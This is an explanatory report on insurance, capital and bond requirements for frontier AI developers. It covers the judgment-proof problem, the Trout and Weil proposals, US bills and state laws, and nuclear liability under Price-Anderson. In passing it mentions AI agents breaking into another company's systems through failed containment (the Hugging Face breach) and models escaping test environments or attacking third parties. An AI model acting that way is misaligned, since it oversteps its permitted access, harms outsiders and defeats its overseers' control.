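# Capital, insurance and financial responsibility requirements for frontier AI developers

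## What is a financial responsibility requirement, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A financial responsibility requirement is a legal duty to show, before or while carrying out an activity, that one can pay for the harm it causes to others. Car insurance is a familiar example. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that governments often put similar duties on construction firms, banks and companies that transport hazardous waste. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes extending the duty to frontier developers, the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by the computing power they use in training, their revenue or their spending.

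Financial responsibility requirements are meant to address the problem that a company can cause more harm than it can pay for. When a court awards damages larger than everything the company owns, the company goes bankrupt, its creditors and victims share what it has, and the rest of the award goes unpaid. Shareholders do not have to make up the difference because they have limited liability, which means they can lose the money they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Courts sometimes make an exception, called piercing the corporate veil, and hold a shareholder, such as a parent company, liable for harm the company did.

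A person or firm is "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Even a large business can be judgment-proof if the accident is large enough. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the examples of drugs with harmful side effects, oil spills and releases of radioactive material.

What a firm owes depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, it must pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it must pay only if it failed to take the care the law requires, which lawyers call due care.

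### Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

The standard analysis is Shavell's of 1986, though he credits J. S. Summers with having already published, in 1983, a comparison of how the two liability rules work on such defendants. The core of it fits in two expressions. Let *x* be the cost of the care a firm takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, *h* the harm an accident does and *y* the firm's assets. Society does best when the firm chooses the *x* that makes

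*x + p(x)h*

as small as possible. Under strict liability the firm minimises a different quantity,

*x + p(x) · min(y, h)*,

because it cannot lose more than it has. If *y* is smaller than *h*, each extra dollar of care saves the firm less than it saves everyone together, and the firm stops spending too early.

A hypothetical firm has $10 billion of assets, and its work carries a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. Expected harm (probability times size) would fall from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so the benefit to society would exceed the cost. But the firm can lose only its $10 billion, so the precaution would cut its own expected loss from $100 million a year to $50 million. The firm declines because the precaution would cost it more than it would save.

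Besides taking too little care, the firm will take on too much risky work. It bears only $100 million a year of a risk that costs $1 billion a year, so it will carry on any work that earns it more than $100 million a year, including work that does far more harm than good. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because the utility can lose no more than its $100 million in assets.

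Negligence gives a firm a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does, because a firm that takes due care escapes liability altogether, rather than only becoming less likely to face it. If courts counted the $200 million precaution as due care, taking it would save this firm its whole expected loss of $100 million, but that is still less than the precaution costs. A firm would find the precaution worthwhile under negligence only if it had more than $20 billion of assets, and under strict liability only if it had more than $40 billion.

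Now suppose the law obliges the firm to carry $50 billion of liability insurance. Leaving aside expenses and profit, an insurer that charges exactly the claims it expects to pay would charge $500 million a year without the precaution and $250 million with it. The precaution therefore saves the firm $250 million in premium. It also saves $50 million in the firm's own expected losses, since a $100 billion accident would use up the policy and still bankrupt the firm. The total saving of $300 million exceeds the precaution's $200 million cost, so the firm takes it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes this mechanism as drawing expected losses forward, because the firm pays for its risk every year, before any accident has happened. The mechanism depends on the insurer pricing the precaution. An insurer that cannot observe the precaution would charge the same premium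 either way.

The firm would not buy this policy voluntarily, because it costs $500 million a year and would leave the firm just as bankrupt after a $100 billion accident. The whole benefit goes to the victims. Shavell makes the same point using the example of a person who has $30,000 and might owe $100,000. If that person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would not otherwise bear. Weil expects AI developers to reason the same way about the largest potential catastrophes, so he wants the cover to be compulsory.

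Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, considered whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, that start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could well go bankrupt, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising money if their investors were still willing to back them. He relied on accounts and valuations from 2025, and both change fast in this industry. Weil considers larger events, and writes that the worst harms AI systems might cause greatly exceed what AI companies would fetch in liquidation. The two positions are compatible, because it is mostly smaller companies that would be unable to pay $20 billion, while none of the companies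 could pay several trillion.

Trout also cautions that the model includes only the assets a firm has today and omits the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. A firm that expects to earn a great deal has more to lose than its balance sheet shows, so it would probably take somewhat more care than the example implies.

### The instruments

A firm can show in several ways that it is able to pay, and a regulator can choose which of them to accept. The table lists the main ones.

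| Instrument | Whose money is at stake | When it pays, and to whom | Who outside the firm watches its conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital buffer: funds from the owners that the firm must keep to absorb losses | The owners' | It absorbs losses as they arise. The money stays in the firm, and victims may have to compete for it with other creditors | A regulator checks the amount, but nobody need check safety |
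| Liability insurance | The insurer's, up to the policy limit (the most the policy will pay) | After a valid claim, to the victims on the firm's behalf | The insurer, which loses money when claims come in |
| Surety bond: a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum | The surety's at first, then the firm's, because the surety may recover what it paid | When the firm fails to meet its obligation, to the beneficiary that the bond names or to a trust fund | The surety, mainly to see whether the firm could repay it |
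| Letter of credit: a bank's commitment to pay on demand | The bank's at first, then the firm's | When the beneficiary presents a valid demand, to that beneficiary or to a trust fund | The bank, mainly to see whether the firm could repay it |
| Parent guarantee | The parent company's | When the subsidiary does not pay, to the victims or to a trust fund | Only the parent, which is outside the firm but inside the group |
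| Self-insurance | The firm's own | When a claim falls due, to the victims | Nobody, beyond a regulator that reads the accounts |
| Captive: an insurance company that the firm itself owns | The firm's own, held in the captive | After a valid claim, to the victims | Nobody, unless the captive passes risk on to an outside insurer |

US rules on hazardous waste use most of these. Owners of treatment, storage and disposal sites must be able to compensate third parties for injuries and property damage caused by accidental releases. EPA's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities* lists what they may use: insurance, a bond, a letter of credit, a trust fund, a corporate guarantee or a financial test, alone or in combination. The sums are small by the standards of AI companies. For sudden accidents such as fires and explosions, the minimum is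 $1 million per occurrence and $2 million a year.

The same sites must also prove that they can pay for their own closure. A firm that uses a bond or a letter of credit must set up a standby trust fund. If the firm defaults, the surety or bank pays into this fund, so that the money goes to the clean-up and not to the firm's other creditors. A firm can instead self-insure by passing a financial test. In one version, it needs a tangible net worth above $10 million and at least six times the estimated costs, most of its assets in the United States, and an investment-grade credit rating. A guarantor must pass the test too, and a parent company that acts as guarantor gives up by contract the protection that limited liability would otherwise have given it.

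Self-insurance can offer less protection than that. GAO's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2017) describes "self-bonding", in which a mining company backs its duty to restore land with its own promise to pay. Of the industries GAO reviewed, only surface coal mining could use it. The promise is worth least when the company has run out of money, which is when it is needed. The same objection applies to a captive insurer, though less visibly, because the firm pays premiums to its own subsidiary, which also bears the loss. Trout would therefore not let AI developers meet an insurance mandate with pure captives, which insure only their parent's group.

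Bonds and letters of credit become more like insurance when the harm exceeds what the firm owns. A surety normally expects the firm to repay it, so it studies the firm's credit more than its safety. But if the firm in the example had posted a $50 billion bond, the surety could recover at most $10 billion after an accident, and probably much less, since the victims would be claiming the same assets. The surety would then be in nearly the same position as an insurer, with the same reason to ask about precautions and to charge more when they are missing.

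### Paying victims and preventing harm

Financial responsibility requirements aim to compensate victims and prevent harm, and a requirement can achieve one aim without fully achieving the other. In the example, victims of the $100 billion accident recover $10 billion if there is no requirement and about $60 billion if the firm must carry a $50 billion policy. That policy leaves $40 billion unpaid, but it is more than enough to make the firm take the precaution, which requires cover of only a little over $30 billion. More expensive precautions require more cover. One that cost $400 million and also halved the risk would still be worth its price to society, but the firm would refuse it unless the required cover exceeded $70 billion.

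A public fund, or insurance that potential victims buy for themselves, could compensate people for their losses without changing the firm's incentives to prevent harm. For this reason, Shavell treated compensation as a separate problem in 1986. By 2005 he suspected that the wish to compensate victims explains most of the requirements in force, but he thought that prevention justifies them better, because courts are a costly way of delivering money. In a US survey that Shavell cites, victims received 42% of what defendants paid out, and the rest went to lawyers and others. That figure describes the tort system as a whole, and it is hard to know how far it would hold for a single enormous accident with one obvious defendant.

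In *Financial responsibility for environmental obligations*, Boyd (2002) reviewed the American rules and judged that they significantly improve cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement, though their design could be better.

### What a licence condition adds

Liability is imposed after an accident, and a judgment-proof firm can disregard most of it. A duty to insure that was enforced only by fines would have some of the same weakness, since a firm that could not pay damages might not be able to pay a large fine either. A licence condition applies before any accident, because the firm may not operate without proof of funds and must stop if its cover lapses.

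Regulators in other fields already impose such requirements. *Banking on “Green Money”* (Boyd, 1996) reports that by the mid-1990s, operators of landfills, underground petroleum tanks, offshore rigs and oil tankers in the United States had to demonstrate adequate capital before they could legally do business. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that airlines must keep a certificate of insurance, or proof of a self-insurance plan, on file with the US Department of Transportation. Much of the value comes from requiring this proof early. EPA tells regulators to obtain assurance while a company is financially healthy, because a company in decline may no longer be able to provide it.

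A licensing authority could order the firm to take the $200 million precaution, and Shavell accepts that direct regulation works where the authority knows what to order. But such an order would not correct the firm's decision to engage in the activity. A firm that obeyed would still create $500 million of expected harm a year while bearing only $50 million of it, so it would do too much of the risky work. Under compulsory insurance, the firm would also pay a premium for the risk that remains after it has complied.

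A financial responsibility requirement also gives outsiders a say in whether a firm operates. If no insurer, surety or bank will back a developer at a price it can afford, the developer cannot lawfully go ahead. When a company has to slow down or change course for this reason, Weil sees that as evidence that the system is working. That argument is persuasive only to the extent that the price reflects the risk. Shavell pointed out that a flat minimum asset requirement also excludes firms that could pay for the harm they are expected to cause but not for the worst accident they might cause.

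## Who has proposed such requirements for AI developers, and what does the law demand today?

Cristian Trout and Gabriel Weil have each proposed legally requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Trout published his plan in 2024, when he was an independent researcher, and modelled it on the liability rules for nuclear power. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, published his in July 2026 as an alternative to the licensed safety auditors that several American legislators favour. No legislature appears to have adopted either plan. California, New York and other states require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the main federal bills would add outside audits. None of these measures appears to require developers to show they could pay for the harm they might cause.

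### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

Most earlier research on AI liability dealt with ordinary accidents. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, names Weil's paper on tort law and existential risk as the exception. Trout himself writes about losses that are catastrophic but still small enough to insure.

Trout's plan covers "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute would have to define these events, and Trout suggests that the definition might refer to the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (a biological weapon, for example) or the people and property harmed, such as critical infrastructure.

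After such an event, the developer would have to compensate outsiders whether or not it had been careless. It could still contest a claim by showing that the claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. Nobody else would be liable, so victims could not sue the business using the model. The law would cap the developer's total liability.

Trout puts the liability on developers because the research he reviews tends to find that they can prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. The companies that operate AI systems can also help, but their influence shrinks as the systems become more autonomous. Making the developer the only liable party also makes the risk easier to insure. Otherwise, an insurer that covered a developer, its cloud provider and a dozen of its customers could face a claim from each of them after a single accident. But an operator then owes victims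 nothing, even if its own carelessness contributed to the harm. This matters little when a model breaks out of its developer's test environment, but more when a customer gives a model control of a power grid and switches off the safeguards.

Trout argues that a cap on liability need not weaken the incentive to take care, because bankruptcy already caps what a company pays, and at a lower level. If the law capped the liability of a firm with $10 billion of assets at $50 billion and required it to insure the full amount, five times as much money would be available to pay victims' claims. Trout also thinks that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, because the risks are so large and uncertain.

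The only figure Trout gives for the cap is $200 billion, as an example, and he does not show how he arrived at it. He expects that a much higher cap would make developers do less without making them more careful. Doing less is not obviously bad, since judgment-proof firms do too much risky work. Trout answers that frontier AI may also bring large benefits to people who do not pay for it, which is a reason to keep premiums affordable. The strength of this argument depends on the size of those benefits, which he does not estimate. He later judged that commercial insurers could cover $20 billion for one company, so a cap near $200 billion would need money from elsewhere. He expects the government to step in for losses that nobody can insure.

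Trout's first reason for making insurance compulsory is that developers are partly judgment-proof, but he adds three others. One is a version of the "winner's curse", the tendency of an auction's winner to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the AI companies that race ahead fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger. Insurance would make them pay a premium this year instead of relying on their own optimistic guess about a distant loss. Another reason is adverse selection. If insurance were voluntary, the riskiest companies would be keenest to buy it, premiums would rise, and safer companies would drop out, which a mandate prevents. Finally, Trout expects insurers to do some of a regulator's work by monitoring developers and lobbying for stricter rules, though he does not claim that they could fully replace public regulation.

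### Insurers in place of hired verifiers

Weil wrote his proposal in response to a rival proposal to have private organisations oversee frontier AI. Many scholars and policymakers favour private oversight because legislators and agencies understand the technology less well than the companies that build it and cannot rewrite rules as fast as it changes. In the leading version, the government sets the safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), which compete to certify developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this idea under the name "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy writer who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, has argued for his own version, and the non-profit Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation.

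Weil objects that the developer would usually choose and pay the verifier. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around for one that is. He compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies that assessed mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The issuers picked the agencies, and competition for their business pushed the agencies towards leniency. In his view, the problem gets worse when certification also protects a developer from lawsuits, because the developer then has a reason to do what certification requires but less reason to look for other ways to reduce risk.

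An insurer also wants the developer's business, but it loses money if it underestimates the risk. The firm in the earlier example could halve its 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by spending $200 million. A verifier that charges the firm $10 million a year may lose the client if it refuses certification. If it certifies the firm without the precaution, it keeps its fee, and in 99 years out of 100 no accident exposes the mistake. An insurer that has sold the firm a $50 billion policy could please the client by charging $250 million a year, the fair premium for a firm that takes the precaution. But without the precaution, expected claims are $500 million a year, so the insurer would lose an average of $250 million a year.

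The loss is an average, but the insurer might collect premiums for decades before the accident happened. A badly run or thinly capitalised insurer could underprice the risk for a long time and then go bankrupt. Weil accepts that bearing risk is not enough to make an insurer a good judge of it. He wants insurers to hold enough capital for the losses they cover, and developers to keep a share of each loss so that they still have something to lose.

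Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private company that manufacturers pay to test their products and whose safety mark appears on billions of them. Weil draws a different lesson from UL's history, because it earned its reputation during decades when it answered to fire insurers. They backed it when it began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, and they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Weil thinks that payment by manufacturers works today because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might hurt, so they insist on a mark they can trust. Frontier AI can harm people who don't buy or use it. If a model attacks another company's computers, for example, its users may suffer no loss and have little reason to demand better testing.

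His preferred comparison is car insurance. Nearly every American state requires car owners to insure against harm to others. Insurers pay when a car hits a pedestrian, who had no say in the choice of car, and they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

Under Weil's scheme, the government would set the minimum cover that developers must carry in different circumstances and would check that insurers are solvent and follow the usual rules of conduct. Each policy would last a year and cover the developer as a whole, so routine updates to a model would not need a new policy. The insurer would reassess the risk in response to larger changes, such as a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works, which anyone could then use to run it) or new capabilities beyond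 those already evaluated. The insurer could also make continued cover conditional on the developer fixing a safety problem.

Weil does not say how large the minimum should be or how the government should choose it. He says, correctly, that the government could set it without judging which models are safe. But it would be guessing unless it had some idea of how much harm a developer might do.

Weil and Trout also disagree about limiting developers' liability. Trout would cap it, while Weil would give developers no immunity, so they would still owe whatever their insurance did not pay. The difference matters most for the richest companies. Under a $200 billion cap, a developer with $500 billion of assets would escape liability it could afford, whereas one with $50 billion could not have paid more than the cap anyway.

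Trout and Weil also treat near misses differently. Trout counts an event that "easily could have" caused a catastrophe as a Critical AI Occurrence, which makes the developer strictly liable for the harm that did occur. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages after a near miss, large enough to cover the risk the developer imposed on everyone else. His approach would make developers pay for dangers that never produce a large claim, but it depends on a victim suing and a court estimating how close the catastrophe came.

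### The case for licensed verifiers

Supporters of IVOs acknowledge the conflict of interest, and answer that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that grades too easily. Weil replies that a public body able to second-guess the verifiers would need the expertise that the government is said to lack, which would leave much less reason to use private verifiers. This is a serious objection, but it overstates how much the public body must know. Detecting a lenient verifier may be easier than writing safety rules for the whole industry. An agency could, for instance, re-test a sample of certified models or compare two verifiers' verdicts on the same model.

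Legislators have also tried to protect the verifiers' independence. California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. The federal FRONTIER Act, the most prominent IVO bill, contains rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and would have the Government Accountability Office examine the market for verifiers every year, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X. Amuse credits the sponsors with seeing the danger but fears that too few verifiers will exist. Such rules would probably remove the crudest conflicts, such as a verifier owning shares in its client, but they do not change who pays the verifier's fee.

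According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have shielded IVOs from liability. This would have made them even less like insurers, because a shielded verifier that certifies a dangerous developer risks its reputation and licence but does not have to compensate anyone.

The best argument for verifiers is that insurance helps least with the largest catastrophes, as Weil concedes. Suppose the firm above also has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and another precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save society an expected $500 million a year. But the insurer can lose only its $50 billion, so the precaution would save it an expected $25 million a year and lower the premium by at most that much. The insurer would still have more at stake than a paid auditor, contrary to what Weil writes, because it would lose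 the whole $50 billion if the courts continued to function. But the premium would reflect only a twentieth of the harm, and the FRONTIER Act directs its verifiers to assess catastrophic risk.

Weil proposes that insurers should have to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones, and that the government should keep direct oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. This weakens his claim that the government could manage without expertise in AI, since somebody in government would have to understand those risks. (Larger pools of money, such as liability shared among developers or government insurance, are a separate answer to the same problem.)

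He also argues that most precautions that reduce ordinary claims also reduce catastrophic risk, including security against model theft, containment during testing and close monitoring of AI agents. His example is the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, and he expects the worst accidents to involve the same failures. The overlap is plausible for models that escape their developer's control but less clear for misuse. Stopping a model from helping to design a pathogen may prevent very few ordinary claims, which would give an insurer little reason to reward it.

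However, Weil notes that an insurer could hire an independent verifier to evaluate the developer. The verifier would then answer to a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. A law could therefore keep licensed verifiers and their technical standards, but require the insurer to choose and pay the verifier. This would meet his main objection while keeping the work done on the IVO bills. Public oversight would still be needed for losses above the policy limit.

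### Bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, describes duties to report critical safety incidents, continuing assessment of the largest developers by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), and civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Weil writes that connecting the bill's verification system to insurance would take an amendment, which implies that the bill had no insurance requirement when he wrote.

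Senate negotiators discussed a separate bill in September. Reuters reported on 11 September that it would impose a "duty of care", obliging developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A few days later, Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that the Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Neither report mentions requiring developers to prove that they could pay for any harm they caused. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

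Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as testing models for serious risks, publishing safety plans and reports on new models, protecting whistleblowers, reporting major incidents and submitting to regular review by outside evaluators. The law firm's summary mentions no duty to hold insurance or capital.

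Another of Trahan's proposals, a discussion draft called the CLAIM Act, would let people sue developers in federal court when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. This would give more victims a valid claim, but it would not add to the money available to pay them, so by itself it would do little about judgment-proof developers.

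Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is the proposal that comes closest to licensing developers like banks. She released an outline on 1 October 2026 but had not introduced a bill by late November. Every AI company would need a public charter, renewed every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Jayapal modelled the system on the oversight of national banks, but the detailed account in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) mentions no capital requirement, one of the main conditions that banks must meet. The outline's "AI Bonds" are payments to Americans, funded by a tax on certain uses of data and by civil penalties, and are unrelated to surety bonds.

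*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should regulate large AI companies as a whole rather than individual models, because a model's computing power is a poor and quickly dated measure of its danger. Its examples of possible duties range from disclosure, through a chief risk officer and independent safety auditors, to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants. It takes no position on which to choose, and its examples also include no financial duties. An insurance or capital requirement would suit this approach well, since a company pays victims out of its assets whichever of its models did the damage.

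The table compares these proposals. The thresholds for the FRONTIER Act come from PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a third-party summary of the bill.

| Proposal | Instrument | Covered firms | Sum | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's 2024 plan | Compulsory liability insurance, with strict, exclusive and capped liability | Developers of frontier models | None fixed. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would add care | Liability arises after a Critical AI Occurrence |
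| Weil's 2026 plan | Compulsory liability insurance, with the insurer acting as verifier | Frontier developers | A minimum that the government would set | Cover is a standing duty. A major change leads the insurer to reassess |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers | "Very large" developers, with thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | No cover required. Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Meeting both thresholds |
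| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered outside evaluators | Developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, under the framework behind the bill | No cover mentioned | Meeting the thresholds |
| Jayapal's outline | Federal charter | All AI companies. Congress itself would approve those worth $1 billion or more | No cover mentioned | Operating as an AI company |
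| Ball and Ramakrishnan's framework | Regulation of the company as a whole, with the duties left open | For example, developers that spend over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research | No cover mentioned | Passing the spending threshold, or planning to |

These thresholds would complicate Weil's suggestion that Congress could simply amend the FRONTIER Act. The bill reserves IVOs for companies with several billion dollars in revenue, partly to spare smaller ones the cost. But the larger companies are among the most able to pay damages. A start-up with little revenue and a dangerous model is more likely to be judgment-proof, and an insurance duty attached to the bill's top tier would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a related weakness in their own approach, since dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. An insurance requirement would therefore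 need its own threshold, based on the harm a developer could do compared with what it could pay.

### The law in December 2026

Congress has not enacted any of these bills, so the binding American rules on frontier developers come mainly from the states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice and two voluntary frameworks, covering developments up to June 2026. CSIS found that all nine require developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess the dangers of their models and take steps to reduce them. Most also require protection against model theft, and many require incident reports. None of these common duties concerns insurance, capital or bonds.

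The state laws differ most on outside audits. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, leaves audits optional and requires developers only to disclose whether they used one. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, originally required third-party evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, makes third-party evaluation compulsory. CSIS observes that the most demanding bills have failed while laws closer to existing industry practice have passed. Compulsory insurance would probably meet more resistance than compulsory audits, since a developer would have to pay for both the audit and the premium.

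Weil reports that Connecticut enacted an AI law in spring 2026 that lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Certification by one of them would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. He says the pilot does not give verifiers an insurer's stake in the outcome, so he treats it as an example of the model he wants to replace.

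California now has an IVO law, SB 813, although Weil wrote on 29 July 2026 that the bill had failed that session. The legislative record in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that one Assembly committee approved the bill on 1 July and another approved it with amendments on 13 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 30 August, and the governor signed the bill on 9 September, a date also given in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Weil described SB 813 as offering certified developers a shield from liability, but legislators amended the bill after he wrote, so his description may not match the law as enacted. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a framework for independent, third-party assessment of safety risks, which is different from a duty to show that one can pay.

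According to CSIS, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and its code of practice for general-purpose models cover more models than any of the American state laws and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The Act does not require third-party evaluation. The duties that CSIS finds in both the code and the state laws again concern safety practices and disclosure.

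Developers still face financial risk under these rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American common law already imposes a duty of reasonable care, so a victim can sue a developer for negligence. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have spelled out that duty for frontier developers and let the state's attorney general seek damages for mass casualties or losses above $500 million. But the law does not ensure, before an accident, that a developer could pay such a judgment.

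A statute requiring insurance could define the events a policy must cover much as existing laws define a catastrophe. CSIS found that current American state bills use thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. The required amount of cover would have to be higher than $1 billion, because that is where a catastrophe begins under these laws, and an insurer liable for only that much would have little reason to care about larger losses.

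Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which changed the prospects for federal legislation. But the National Law Review notes that most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and that President Trump, whose administration has opposed binding safety mandates, keeps his veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so states might have more freedom to require insurance. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. None of the reported changes would require developers to carry insurance or hold capital.

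## How does nuclear liability insurance work, and how much of it carries over to AI?

Trout modelled his plan on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents. The Act requires the operator of a nuclear power plant to insure against harm to the public, and the owners of all large reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the policy pays. It also caps their combined liability.

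Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies were reluctant to build reactors. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explain that a 1954 law had opened nuclear power to private firms, but they could not buy enough insurance. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover. They pooled their resources to offer nuclear plants $60 million, but a serious accident could have cost far more. Utilities and equipment suppliers indicated that they would probably stay out of the industry unless Congress limited their liability.

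The original Act capped liability at $560 million per accident. The operator's insurance covered the first $60 million and the federal government covered the next $500 million, so taxpayers backed 89% of the total.

In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's share with retrospective premiums, which are payments that every member of an industry owes after any one of them has an accident. The owner of each large reactor had to promise up to $5 million. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in 1982, these promises totalled $400 million. Policy limits had risen to $160 million by then, so the two together equalled the $560 million cap and the government no longer had to pay anything below it. Congress has since raised the premiums several times, and in 2024 it extended the Act to the end of 2065. The NRC had recommended extending it by only ten years, mainly because companies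 were starting to deploy new reactor designs, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021).

### How a claim passes through the layers

If an accident at a plant with one reactor causes $3 billion of harm to the public, the operator's own insurance policy pays the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme, including the operator that had the accident, cover the remaining $2.5 billion by paying about $26.3 million for each reactor they own.

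An owner can owe up to about $158 million per reactor for each accident, plus a 5% surcharge if claims exceed the available funds. The table adds up the layers of coverage, using figures from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Sum | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's policy | Insurers | $500 million per site | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors | 95 × $158 million = $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
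| Surcharge | The same owners | 95 × $7.9 million = $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Harm above the cap | Congress decides | No fixed sum | No limit |

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. At that rate, they would take more than six years to pay the full retrospective premiums. The yearly limit protects owners from financial trouble, but victims of a very large accident might wait years for part of their money. Arceneaux and colleagues examined the accounts of selected owners and concluded that they could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year.

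The $15 billion consists of promises by the owners, not money held in advance. If some owners default, the insurers will advance up to $30 million for one accident, which is only slightly more than one reactor's payment for one year. The system therefore depends on nearly all the owners staying solvent.

If damages from an accident exceeded the cap, victims would depend on Congress for further compensation. The Act sets out a procedure for considering it but does not specify a source of funding.

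Reactors below 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premiums. The larger ones among them need a policy of between $4.5 million and $74 million, and the government pays for any further harm up to $560 million. The NRC sets the size of the policy with a formula that includes the reactor's capacity and the number of people living nearby. An AI law could similarly base the required cover on how much harm a developer might do. But the 100-megawatt threshold applies to each reactor separately, so a large plant made up of small reactors can stay below it. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has proposed plants with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Such a plant could produce 462 megawatts with a single policy of at most $74 million. A threshold based on the computing power used to train each AI model would have the same weakness, since a developer could train several models just below it.

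### Who is liable, and what victims must prove

Trout wants the developer to be the only party liable for an AI catastrophe. American nuclear law has a similar effect. The firms that designed or maintained a reactor can still be liable for an accident, but the operator's cover pays on their behalf, so victims can claim from the operator without first working out which company was at fault.

This arrangement also spares insurers from claims on several policies after one accident, so they can offer the operator more cover. But it leaves victims with only one source of insurance money, because ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

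In 1966, Congress made it easier for victims of severe nuclear accidents to claim compensation. If the NRC classifies an accident as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator loses most of its legal defences. Victims must prove their injury or property damage, the amount of their loss and that the radioactive release caused it. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless, so the rule amounts to strict liability. The operator also cannot argue that a claim is too late if the victim sues within three years of learning about the injury and its cause.

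Proving that radiation caused a cancer can still be hard, because the cancer may appear decades after exposure and could have another cause. Some recent claims concern exposures in the 1960s.

### What insurers have paid, and what an accident could cost

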